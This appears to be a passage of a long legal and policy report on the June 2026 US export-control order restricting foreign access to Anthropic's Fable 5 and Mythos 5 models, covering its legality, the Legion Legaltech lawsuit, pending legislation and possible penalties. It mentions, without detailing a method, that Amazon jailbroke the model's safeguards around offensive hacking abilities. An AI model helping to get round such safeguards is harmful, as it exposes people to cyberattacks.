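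The government's position makes more sense as a judgement about the underlying model than about Amazon's examples. An official told Axios that other models were not a comparable threat because none had reached the level of Mythos. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using those abilities, so even a small gap might matter. But this argument applied just as well on 9 June, when Anthropic admitted that the safeguards were not perfect and officials raised no objection. A Semafor columnist blamed the company for praising its safeguards so highly that the inevitable jailbreak surprised officials in Washington. That surprise may explain the government's reaction, but it doesn't make the jailbreak more dangerous.

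A person familiar with the matter told Albergotti that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The source did not say which group or how it might have gained access, and Anthropic said the White House never raised the subject in their talks about the jailbreak. The suspicion may have stemmed from the earlier dispute about the Korean company.

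On the published evidence, Anthropic was right that Amazon's findings did not justify recalling the model. Officials may have had classified reasons to think otherwise, but Anthropic says they did not share any with the company before the deadline, and they did not make any public afterwards.

### Reactions

Security professionals mostly sided with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls, and about 100 people had signed it by 15 June, including staff at Nvidia, Adobe and Google. The signatories argued that taking the best tools from defenders was dangerous while adversaries were advancing quickly. They also wrote that models like Mythos were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 does this better than any other model.

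Moussouris had seen export controls hurt defenders before. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement among dozens of countries, added "intrusion software" to its list but defined it so broadly that the controls also covered reporting security flaws and responding to attacks. She spent years helping to renegotiate the wording. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a security research centre at Georgetown University, told the Financial Times that export controls were "very poorly suited" to the government's aim, because they cut off allies when those allies were supposed to be using the model for cyber defence. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that developers might now tell the government less about their models.

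Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether the Commerce Department had requested a voluntary pause before issuing the order, and how much time had passed between its first warning and the letter. They also asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and what Anthropic had to do to get the requirement lifted. They wanted answers by 26 June.

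S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, answered similar questions at a House hearing in July. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done that analysis itself, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing centre. He also confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the letter, and said they did not need to. When a congressman asked how the government could get the next developer to cooperate voluntarily, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the executive order.

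The European Commission, which had only recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models, said that they were useful for cyber defence but also raised serious security concerns. It said it was assessing what the order meant for Europeans. It warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to HEAL Security. National politicians were blunter. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls another country's infrastructure can unplug it. In Britain, the MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable.

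Customers had the model for three days before losing access without warning. One of them, the legal technology company Legion Legaltech, sued the government on 23 June. Others began looking for models that nobody could switch off, and Fortune (2026) reported that many more American businesses were discussing open models after the shutdown. The most capable open models, however, came from China. A company can run a Chinese model on its own cloud servers so that no data goes back to China, but doing so could still hurt its reputation, and Washington might one day bar American firms from using such models too.

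## Was the order lawful?

No court ruled on the order of 12 June, because the Commerce Department lifted it first. Under the text of the regulations, the department had a good claim to control copies of the models' weights and an arguable claim over some of the models' answers. It had a weak claim over the use of a model running on somebody else's computers, which was the kind of access nearly all customers had.

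Commerce had already sent "is informed" letters fairly regularly, according to Just Security, mostly over chips and chip-making equipment bound for China. But Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described applying export law to the mere use of a model as unprecedented. A chip sold abroad leaves the country, whereas a hosted model's weights stay where they are and access to its capabilities crosses the border, as Reddie (2026) put it in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

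### Is a reply an export?

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), a company exports an item by sending it out of the United States "in any manner". It also makes a deemed export if it releases or transfers "technology" or source code, "but not object code", to a foreign person inside the country. Under the Bureau's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release occurs only when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when someone exchanges technology or source code with a foreign person in speech or writing.

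**The weights** fit the definitions best. Sending the file to a foreign company would be an export, and Rozenshtein regards the weights as the technology itself. But Anthropic's customers never received the weights, so a control on them would not have affected ordinary users and would mainly have affected the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic could have argued that even the staff's access was exempt, because the deemed-export rule excludes object code, and weights resemble object code in that machines run them and people can't read them. BIS evidently considered weights to be technology when it wrote the AI Diffusion Rule, which listed them under the code 4E091, since the "E" denotes technology in the regulations.

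Rozenshtein also offers the government a cleverer theory, based on the model's answers. The regulations define technology as "information necessary" to develop or use a controlled item, and some hacking tools are controlled items. If Fable 5 explained to a foreign user how to build one, the explanation might be technology, and sending it would clearly be a release.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) left room for this theory. A company had asked about an online shop whose customers used programs on its servers without downloading them. BIS replied that this involved no export of software, but that "there may be export of technology". In a 2009 opinion, BIS had decided that a company renting out computing power is not the exporter of whatever its customers make with it. Anthropic would have had trouble relying on the 2009 opinion,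 because it concerned customers who do the work themselves on rented servers, and Fable generates the answer for the customer.

But Lutnick's letter did not use this theory. He named no category of answer and no controlled item that the answers might help someone build. He required a licence for the two models as a whole, although most of what people asked of Fable had nothing to do with controlled items. According to Harvard Law Review, an answer nobody has requested does not exist yet, so a foreign user has at most potential access to it. To justify stopping every answer, the government needed to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous ones. The two sides disagreed on that factual question, and the published evidence favoured Anthropic.

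The order was weakest on access to the running model, largely because of what the Bureau of Industry and Security had itself written. Its *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology or software is not a release, because such access reveals nothing. Even a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release. A person who types a question into Fable sees neither its weights nor its source code.

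BIS also wrote in 2016 that its regulations "do not control services as such". It named two exceptions, one for certain work on missiles and on chemical and biological weapons, and one for servicing an item involved in a violation. The 2014 opinion is even closer to the facts of June. In it, BIS described a foreign user who sends data to an American server and gets processed data back, which is very nearly what prompting a model involves. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) credits that opinion with allowing online software to grow into an industry without every customer interaction becoming a potential export.

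The government had replies to this. Latham & Watkins cautions that BIS tied its cloud opinions to particular facts and never meant them as a complete set of rules. The 2014 opinion concerned programs that process a customer's data, while a frontier model adds knowledge of its own. The exclusion for object code applies only to deemed exports inside the United States. It might help a French engineer in California, but emailing object code to France is still an export. For a customer in Paris, the better argument is that Anthropic never sent the model anywhere.

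The closest the regulations come to controlling access is a rule about passwords and decryption keys (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2016). Anyone who hands over a key, knowing that it will release controlled technology or software (including object code) without a required licence, needs a licence to hand over the key. A Fable account differs from such a key, though a government lawyer could compare the two, because logging in only lets the user ask questions and does not open the file of weights.

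The government's most serious argument that access amounts to transfer is based on distillation, which means extracting a model's abilities by querying it systematically. Anthropic itself has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have done this to its models. Harvard Law Review responds that a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations do not treat giving someone object code in the United States as releasing the source code. If the possibility of that laborious extraction doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model one.

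A court might still find distillation more worrying, since a successful distiller gains much of what a control on weights is meant to protect. But distilling a model takes a huge number of queries, so the danger would justify limits on bulk use, or on particular customers, far more easily than a ban on all foreigners, however few queries they make.

### The two provisions in the letter

Even if a court accepted that using Fable was an export, Lutnick would still have needed a legal basis for requiring a licence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), he cited section 744.22(b) of the export regulations and section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act.

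The first power is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. BIS can require a licence for "specific exports" of any item covered by its regulations if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a military-intelligence use in certain countries. Because the rule covers "any item", the government did not have to put AI models on a control list first. The definitions did not help the government, because they limit the power to certain uses and countries. A military-intelligence use means developing, producing, operating or maintaining certain military items, or building something into them, to support an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed forces. The countries are China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela and two further groups that include Iran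 and North Korea.

Lutnick's letter covered every foreign national, but a deemed export to a Canadian counts as an export to Canada, which is not one of the listed countries. The government's best reply is that the regulation covers items at risk of "diversion", and a Chinese intelligence unit could use a Canadian as a front. This was probably the department's theory. When it eased the restrictions on Mythos 5 on 26 June, it wrote that it had evaluated "diversion risks", Axios reported.

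The risk of diversion can explain a worldwide order, but the same argument would apply to almost any useful American product, since foreign spies might use a front to get it. The regulation concerns the risk from specific exports.

The licensing procedure is also poorly suited to civilian users. BIS reviews applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial, and the applicant must supply everything it knows about the military-intelligence use. That makes sense for a shipment that may end up with Russian military intelligence. But to get a license for a British hospital, Anthropic would have had to describe a military use that did not exist and then overcome the presumption of denial.

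The second provision has the opposite problem. Its purpose, controlling new technology that is essential to national security, fits a frontier model well, and it requires no link to a listed country. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4817* also expressly allows interim controls "by informing a person that a license is required for export", so a letter to one company was a proper form. But the power applies only to technology that the government has already identified through a process that the same section sets out. The president leads that process with several departments, including Defense, Energy and State. They must consider how far the technology has developed abroad, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would keep it from spreading. They must also give the public notice and a chance to comment.

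Fable 5 had been on the market for three days, too short a time for anyone to have put the model itself through that process. The government would have had to show that it had identified a broader category of technology earlier. The statute's wording is against its other possible argument, that Congress allowed interim controls so that officials could act before the process was finished. Interim controls are one of the ways to regulate technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", so they let the department act before it has published a regulation, but not before anyone has identified the technology.

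### Published software and free speech

According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could plausibly rely on the exception for published software because so many people were using Fable. That seems generous to Anthropic, since Fable's customers never received a copy they could pass on.

The exception for published technology and software would protect an open-weight release much better. When BIS revised the definition in 2016, one commenter noted that a company could apparently free controlled technology from the rules by publishing it, and another called posting it on the internet a loophole. BIS still confirmed that published technology and software are not subject to its regulations. If Anthropic had posted Fable's weights on 9 June, the department would have had a weaker case on 12 June, even though the model would have been far harder to contain. BIS would have needed to send its letter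 before publication, and Bernstein challenged a licence requirement for publishing in the 1990s.

Anthropic's own First Amendment claim would have been less familiar than Bernstein's, because he wanted to publish code he had written and Anthropic did not want to publish Fable's code. The claim would have had to rest on the model's answers, either as the company's speech or as information its users have a right to receive. Foreigners abroad generally cannot invoke the First Amendment, so an American speaker or user would have had to bring the claim. The order had some features that troubled the judges in *Bernstein*. It had no end date, it left each licence to officials' discretion, and it blocked harmless answers along with dangerous ones.

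The government could reply that it was regulating what a tool can do, regardless of the ideas it expresses. It could also dispute that model-generated text is anybody's speech. A judge who doubted that the order was lawful would probably prefer to avoid these questions by deciding the case on the meaning of "export".

Congress has also given information some protection by statute. The Berman Amendment bars the president from using emergency economic powers to control "informational materials". Harvard Law Review describes this as a limit that the export regulations lack, but section 4817 forbids the Commerce Secretary to use its interim controls on the materials the amendment protects. The limit therefore applied to at least one of Lutnick's two grounds. It is doubtful that Fable's answers qualify, because the exemption in the sanctions rules protects material that already exists, and Fable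 writes its answers on request.

### Why emergency powers were no easier

The Berman Amendment is one reason the government could not simply have used sanctions law. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president restrict many kinds of dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. It suits hosted models better than export control in one respect, because it covers transactions as well as exports. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services, so the Treasury would not have needed to claim that a reply to a prompt releases technology.

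According to Harvard Law Review, however, this basis would have been even weaker. Executive Order 13873, an existing emergency order, covers information technology, but its purpose is to keep risky foreign products out of the United States, and it directs agencies to determine which countries or people are foreign adversaries. An order that treated every Canadian and Briton as a risk would be hard to fit within it. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter. Commerce could not easily adopt the Treasury's broad reading of "transaction" either, because the two departments act under different statutes.

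### What a challenger could argue in court

A company that objects to a federal agency's decision would normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act. A judge can then set the decision aside if the agency acted arbitrarily, failed to explain itself or skipped a required public comment period. Congress ruled out most such suits over export controls. The exemption, in section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, covers both the act's rules for making decisions and its chapter on judicial review. The most common complaint about the June order, that the evidence was thin, was therefore among the hardest to bring to court.

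The exemption does not mention constitutional claims or claims that an official exceeded the powers granted by the statute. Courts have traditionally heard both, even where Congress has restricted ordinary review. But a challenger who claims that an official exceeded a statute usually has to show a plain violation, and a better reading of the law may not be enough. The missing identification process might meet that standard, since the requirement is explicit. The argument about access is less likely to meet it, because a judge could find BIS's old position more convincing and still think the new one was not plainly forbidden.

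Anthropic could also have argued that it had no fair chance to respond. In August, Judge Lin accepted a similar argument about the Pentagon's supply-chain designation. The government would answer that it had telephoned first and that the danger was urgent.

Judges also tend to defer to the executive on national security, but the supply-chain cases show that this deference is unpredictable. Law360's *Judge Wary Of DOD Excuse For Anthropic Security Risk Label* reported that Lin seemed unconvinced at a July hearing that the Pentagon had been responding to a credible threat. Two months later, the D.C. Circuit accepted the Pentagon's reasoning under a different statute. Anthropic told the court that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The D.C. Circuit would also hear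 any appeal from the federal trial court in Washington, where the only known lawsuit over the Fable order began.

Judicial deference would have helped the government most on whether Amazon's jailbreak was dangerous. It should matter less in deciding what "export" means, because judges can interpret the word without predicting what a foreign intelligence service might do.

### Legion Legaltech v. United States

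Anthropic negotiated with the government and did not sue over the order, but one of its customers, Legion Legaltech, filed suit in Washington on 23 June. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* listed Lutnick among the defendants. Arthur Rothrock, Legion's chief executive, said he was suing because the government could do the same to another developer, such as OpenAI.

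Legion was a better plaintiff than most American customers because its software team included Canadians working from Canada, whom the order barred directly. Customers with American staff lost Fable partly because Anthropic decided to shut the model off for everyone. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that it could never regain the ground it lost to competitors.

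Legion LegalTech relied on a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency powers act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that the models' output was informational material. Legion asked the court to vacate the order and planned to seek a preliminary ruling to block its enforcement, according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. Vacating an agency's decision is the usual remedy under the Administrative Procedure Act, so the government would probably have begun by arguing that export controls are exempt from that act.

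Anthropic was not a party to the suit and did not publicly back it. When asked about it, the company repeated that it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter.

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* records that the controls ended on 30 June. Legion then voluntarily dropped its claims, according to Sawicki's report of 7 July, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (2026). The case lasted about two weeks and produced no ruling on whether using a model is an export. Commerce had not abandoned its position. Its letter of 26 June exempted certain organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for "deemed exports", which implies that the requirement had validly covered them.

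### The questions from Congress and Kessler's answers

The four members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June had raised several of these legal problems. In the letter, from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, they asked whether the Commerce Department had followed the interagency and public notice process before treating the models as an emerging technology, and if not, what authority allowed it to skip that process. The letter cited the wrong paragraph of section 4817, but the requirement is real. The members also asked for the factual basis for the supposed military-intelligence risk and the names of everyone who had helped with the technical evaluations. They asked whether Commerce planned to send similar letters to other developers, and whether it would go through a public rulemaking if it meant to apply the control generally.

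At the House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, explained why he thought other agencies had not needed to review the letter. He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but "we don't necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process" for "is informed" letters, S&P Global reported.

That is a fair answer for section 744.22, which requires only that BIS notify the company, but it does not settle whether the order met section 4817. The interagency process in that section concerns which technologies the government may control, not whether other departments approve a particular letter or licence. If Commerce had identified no suitable technology, it could still defend the order under section 744.22, but it would need to show the link to military intelligence, which Lutnick never explained.

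Kessler's remark about the "tools" BIS could use on developers who did not follow the June executive order created another difficulty, because the review in that order is voluntary. BIS may require a licence because of the risk an export poses. A company that received a similar letter after refusing an early review could quote Kessler as evidence that BIS was punishing the refusal. The government would answer that it cannot judge the risk of a model it has not seen. That is reasonable, but BIS would still have to show a risk of the kind the regulation describes.

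Members of both parties were uneasy about the lack of general rules. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". But *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that he also described the restrictions as a step towards objective standards for reviewing frontier models across the government.

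### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill already before Congress in June, would have given BIS much of the power it claimed by adding "remote access" to the activities it can regulate alongside exports. The House version (*Remote Access Security Act*, Congressional Record, 2026) defines this as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location than the item's. The Commerce Secretary must also determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

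The sponsors were mainly concerned about chips. American rules stop Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, but those companies can often rent time on them in data centres elsewhere. "You can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either," Representative Bill Huizenga told the House.

The sponsors' explanations of the bill are awkward for the administration. Mike Lawler, who introduced it, said in January that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items". Senator Dave McCormick, a sponsor of the Senate version, said BIS had "no authority to require a license" when foreigners train AI models remotely on controlled chips. Rozenshtein likewise sees the House's vote for the bill as a sign that existing law does not normally cover foreign use of American online software. If a foreign company can use a controlled chip remotely without a licence, it is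 hard to explain why it needs one to get an answer from a model running on that chip.

A court would treat this as useful but limited evidence. Legislators' statements in 2026 cannot settle what Congress meant when it passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018, and Congress sometimes spells out a power that an agency arguably already has. Some supporters were also more careful. Sen. McCormick's office claimed only, in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), that the 2018 act "does not explicitly address remote access". IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* describes the bill as clarifying BIS's authority.

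The House version would probably have covered Fable 5, because the model is an item on a server and customers elsewhere reach it over the internet. Even a foreign engineer in Seattle using a server in Virginia would fall within the definition, so the government would no longer need to call the engineer's access a deemed export. The Commerce Secretary would have to tell two congressional committees about any planned regulations, the risk behind them and their likely economic effects, but the committees could not veto the regulations.

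The Senate version is narrower. According to Latham & Watkins, it refers to remote access for training AI models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking or abusive surveillance. Someone who asks Fable to check a contract is not training a model, so a licence requirement like June's might still lack a clear basis. IAPS also considers the Senate's definition of cloud infrastructure too narrow and wants it expanded.

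An earlier version of the Remote Access Security Act passed the House in September 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The House passed the current version on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, and the Senate version went to the Banking Committee. The bill had not become law by 25 June, when FDD Action, a national security advocacy group, endorsed it in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

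## What refusing to comply would have cost

Anthropic had a plausible legal case against the June order, yet it shut both models down within hours and never sued. Keeping them running would have put the company at risk if its reading of export law was wrong. BIS could have fined it for every violation and cut off its exports without first going to court, and prosecutors could have charged its executives.

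### The penalties

The U.S. Code's *Penalties* section on export controls caps the civil fine for each violation at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Inflation adjustments had raised the $300,000 figure to $374,474 by January 2025, according to the eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*. Vought (2026), in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, told agencies to keep the 2025 figures because a government shutdown had left them without the price data for a new adjustment.

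| Penalty | Limit | State of mind required | Who imposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil fine | $374,474 per violation, or twice the transaction's value if greater | None | BIS, after offering a hearing |
| Criminal fine | $1 million per violation | Willful | A federal court |
| Prison, for individuals | 20 years | Willful | A federal court |
| Denial of export privileges | Set case by case | None | BIS, after offering a hearing |
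| Temporary denial order | 180 days, renewable | None, but a violation must be imminent or under way | BIS, without hearing the company first |
| Denial after a conviction | 10 years | Whatever the crime itself required | The Commerce Secretary |

A civil fine does not require bad intent. BIS has explained that this lets it bring civil cases in a much wider range of circumstances than criminal ones. If an Anthropic engineer had left one foreign account active by mistake, the company could have owed a fine even though nobody had committed a crime.

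Keeping the service running on purpose could have counted as a willful violation. In its settlement guidelines, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 766*, BIS treats conduct as willful when someone decides to act knowing that the act would violate US law. Lutnick had addressed his letter to Amodei and warned of criminal penalties. Executives who sincerely thought the order invalid could have said they did not believe they were breaking the law, but a jury would have had to accept their legal theory over a written warning from the Commerce Secretary.

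A denial order can do more damage than a fine. According to BIS's *Penalties* page, a company under such an order may not take part in any transaction covered by the export regulations, and other businesses may not take part in its exports. Those regulations cover everything physically located in the United States. If using a model counts as exporting it, as the government maintained in June, a denial order could have stopped Anthropic from offering any of its models to foreigners, including Opus 4.8, which Lutnick's letter did not restrict. BIS can issue a temporary order within days and can renew it for up to a year if the company repeatedly violates the regulations.

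### A worked example

Suppose Anthropic had kept serving 1,000 foreign accounts after the letter arrived, each paying $200 a month, and BIS counted one violation per account. Twice $200 is $400, so the higher fixed amount would apply to each violation. The maximum civil fine would be 1,000 × $374,474, or about $374 million.

The total depends heavily on what counts as a violation. If each account held ten sessions with the model and BIS counted each session as a violation, there would be 10,000 violations and the maximum penalty would be about $3.7 billion. Congress plainly didn't write the formula with consumer software in mind. For 100 million foreign accounts and one violation each, it gives about $37 trillion, more than the American economy produces in a year.

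BIS's October 2026 settlement with Lambda Research, a small company that makes optical design software, is the closest guide to how the agency might count violations. Legal 500's *BIS Enforcement Action Highlights Export Control Risks For Software Updates* (2026) explains that BIS treated each of 54 automatic updates to two restricted customers, which were Chinese or Chinese-owned, as a separate violation, but counted each yearly support subscription only once. The government could compare a session to an update, since something new crosses the border each time, while Anthropic could compare an account to a subscription.

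BIS would probably have settled for much less than the maximum. Under its guidelines, it first decides whether a case is "egregious". If it is not, and the company did not report itself, the starting point for the penalty is at most the value of the transactions, which would be $200,000 for a month's service to the 1,000 accounts. In an egregious case, the starting point can be anything up to the statutory maximum. BIS then adjusts the figure for factors such as how quickly the company stopped, how well it cooperated, and whether officials would have granted a licence if it had asked. In cases that settle before formal charges reach an administrative law judge, BIS also generally charges only the most serious violation per transaction, so it might not count sessions separately.

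BIS would almost certainly have classed open defiance as egregious. It gives most weight to willfulness, awareness and harm to the aims of the controls, and it considers whether the company had prior notice and whether senior managers were involved. Anthropic would have done badly on each of these. It also could not have counted on arguing that a licence would probably have been approved, because the regulation Lutnick cited carries a presumption of denial. The fine would therefore have started far above $200,000, though past settlements suggest it would have ended well below $374 million. Lambda's 66 violations, for example, carried a maximum penalty of at least $24.7 million, but BIS set the penalty at $2 million and will waive it if the company complies for a year.

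The formula is even harder to apply to an open-weight release. If a developer published a model in breach of an order, BIS might count the release as one export or count every download separately. A free file has no sale price to double, but when BIS cannot otherwise establish what a transaction was worth, the guidelines let it use the item's market value, which could be very large for a frontier model.

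### How BIS has enforced its rules

The largest penalty BIS has imposed on its own was against a company that defied its rules almost openly. In August 2020, BIS extended its controls on the Chinese company Huawei to some products made abroad with American technology. The next month Seagate, an American maker of hard disk drives, announced that it would keep doing business with Huawei, although its only two competitors had stopped. BIS (2023) said that Seagate then supplied more than 7.4 million drives, worth about $1.1 billion, in 429 violations ending in September 2021. Seagate settled in April 2023 for $300 million and a suspended five-year denial order.

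Seagate's $300 million fine was less than 14% of the statutory maximum, which was at least $2.2 billion. But BIS estimated that the fine was more than twice the company's net profit from the sales, so by that estimate Seagate lost money by defying the restrictions. It could pay the fine in quarterly instalments of $15 million over five years, according to AnandTech's *Seagate to Pay $300 Million Fine For Supplying Hard Drives to Huawei*.

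Cadence, which makes chip-design software, broke the rules secretly. Employees of its Chinese subsidiary sold to a military university under an alias, and the subsidiary's head of sales told colleagues to avoid the university's name in English because the subject was "too sensitive". The illegal sales began in 2015, and Cadence settled ten years later. BIS (2025) fined it $95 million, and it also agreed to plead guilty to criminal conspiracy. BIS and the Department of Justice each credited part of what Cadence paid the other, so it paid more than $140 million in total, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*.

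The case of Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking machines, is the most instructive for an AI developer because it began with the same instrument BIS used against Fable 5, an "is informed" letter. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) describes the letter, dated 25 September 2020, which required a licence for certain sales to SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. The company had already planned to finish some machines in South Korea and ship them to China from there. The day after the letter, a manager told staff to go into "hyper drive" on the Korean plan. Applied Materials applied for licences to ship from the United States, but it also sped up the Korean plan because it feared losing business to foreign competitors if the licences came late or not at all.

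BIS added SMIC to the Entity List that December, and most of the 56 charges are based on that listing. One charge concerns an attempted shipment in November, when the licence requirement still came from the letter. BIS will therefore charge a company with breaching such a letter even if the shipment never arrives.

Applied Materials (2026) told investors that it had misunderstood how the regulations applied. It had, in effect, acted on its own reading of the law and waited to see whether the government agreed. BIS (2026) fined it about $252 million in a settlement in February 2026, more than five years after the letter. The fine was twice the value of the goods and the most the statute allows. BIS also noted that the executives responsible no longer worked at the company. TrendForce, citing Reuters, reported that the Justice Department and the securities regulator closed their investigations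 without action.

Such delays make fines a weaker deterrent for AI developers, because a developer could sell a model and replace it twice before being fined. The delays do not protect a developer from a temporary denial order, however, and BIS was becoming more aggressive. It reported about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties for 2025, up from about $16 million the year before, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*.

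Officials also wanted larger fines. BIS's enforcement chief told Congress that the existing ones were "not enough to punish and deter bad actors" (Free Press Journal, *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*). A bill described in *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement* (Office of Congressman Keith Self, 2025) would raise the civil maximum to $1.2 million per violation or four times the transaction's value. At $1.2 million each, the maximum for the 1,000 accounts above would be $1.2 billion.

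### Pressure from other companies and investors

Anthropic would have needed other companies' help to defy the order. Federal law forbids anyone to store, finance or otherwise service an item covered by the export regulations while knowing that a violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. A cloud company that kept hosting Fable 5 for foreign users, or a payment firm that kept collecting their subscriptions, would also have risked penalties. Neither could have claimed not to know about the order, since Anthropic announced it publicly on 12 June. Amazon, a major cloud provider, had reported the jailbreak to the government and was unlikely to take that risk.

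BIS also reads "knowledge" broadly. In the Cadence case, it relied on facts that gave the company reason to know of a violation, including awareness that one was highly probable, as Mondaq's *$140M US Export Controls Enforcement Action for Reason to Know* explains. Greenberg Traurig warned Anthropic's customers that their systems might automatically send requests from foreign staff to the controlled models, and advised them to find and disable those connections.

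Banks often act before regulators do. In December 2024 a bank refused payments from a Russian customer of Container Manufacturing, an Ohio company that makes parts for drinks-can machinery. The company then asked the customer about placing its orders in a partner's name. According to Mondaq's *BIS Settlement Highlights Russia Export Control Risks For EAR99 Items*, BIS said the bank's refusal should have made the company stop and resolve the problem. BIS fined the company $1 million over goods worth about $265,000. If a developer's bank or host stops serving it, the developer loses that service even if regulators do nothing, and BIS can later cite the withdrawal as a warning the developer ignored.

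The statute covers anyone who permits or approves a violation, so a manager who signed off on continued service could be liable along with the company. Besides prison, executives risk a ban on exporting. After a conviction, the Commerce Secretary can extend the offender's ban to people and firms connected with the offender, including through a "position of responsibility".

Refusing to comply would also have put Anthropic's government business at risk. The SUNY Research Foundation's *Export Control Penalties and Sanctions* lists suspension or debarment from government contracts among the consequences of a violation. In June Anthropic was in court arguing that the Pentagon had no good reason to call it a security risk. Deliberately breaking a national security order would have given the government such a reason, and given civilian agencies a ground for dropping Claude unrelated to the company's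 speech.

Refusing to comply would also have affected Anthropic's dealings with investors. A listed company must disclose legal trouble that would matter to its shareholders, and SiliconANGLE's *Cadence settles with US government over export violation, agreeing to $140.6M penalty* (2025) reports that Cadence admitted its violations in a securities filing. Anthropic's shares did not trade publicly in June, but it still could not lawfully have misled prospective investors about a deliberate violation. To describe the violation accurately, it would have had to tell them that the fine had no obvious upper limit.

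### Disobeying first or suing first

A developer that thinks an order is unlawful can obey it and challenge it in court, or ignore it and argue the point when the government brings a case. If ignoring it works, the developer loses no customers and no time. An order that exceeds the agency's powers is invalid, so a developer that proved this should owe nothing. Someone who disobeys a judge's injunction generally cannot use this defense, because courts expect people to obey an injunction while they appeal it.

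But the government chooses when the argument takes place. BIS could wait for years while violations accumulated, or issue a temporary denial order in the first week. In a civil case, the developer would first have to persuade an administrative law judge, who hears cases for federal agencies, that the Commerce Secretary had misread his powers. A criminal case would reach an ordinary court sooner, but it would put executives on trial.

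BIS gives lower penalties to companies that settle. Under its guidelines, a company that fights may face every available charge and should usually expect a higher penalty, even if it settles after litigation has begun. A developer that disobeyed so that it could prove the order invalid would have to fight, because a settlement would end the case without a ruling. It would therefore face a penalty closer to the $374 million in the example than to what most companies pay.

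Suing first is usually safer because a developer that loses owes no penalty and remains bound by an order it was already obeying. It can also ask the judge to suspend the order while the case continues. But suing takes time. In its other dispute, Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's supply-chain designation on 9 March and won its first injunction 17 days later, which is fast. If it had sued over Fable 5 on Monday 15 June and the court had moved at the same speed, it would have won on 2 July, two days after the government lifted the order. A slower or more deferential judge would have given it no relief, just as the D.C. Circuit gave it none in April when it refused to pause the second designation.

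A developer that wins in court may still never recover what it lost. Its customers will have moved to other models, and companies generally cannot claim lost sales from the government when an official misreads a statute. Suing before releasing the model is the better choice for a company with American staff, assets and suppliers, but it does little to save the release unless a judge steps in almost immediately.

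Mondaq noted that while the order was in force, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on users' citizenship, presumably to comply more narrowly. With that data, it could have restored Americans' access if the talks had dragged on.

No frontier developer had openly disobeyed an order of this kind by the end of June 2026, but only Anthropic had received one, and it complied the same evening. Greenberg Traurig described the letter as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

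## How the models were cleared for release, June and July 2026

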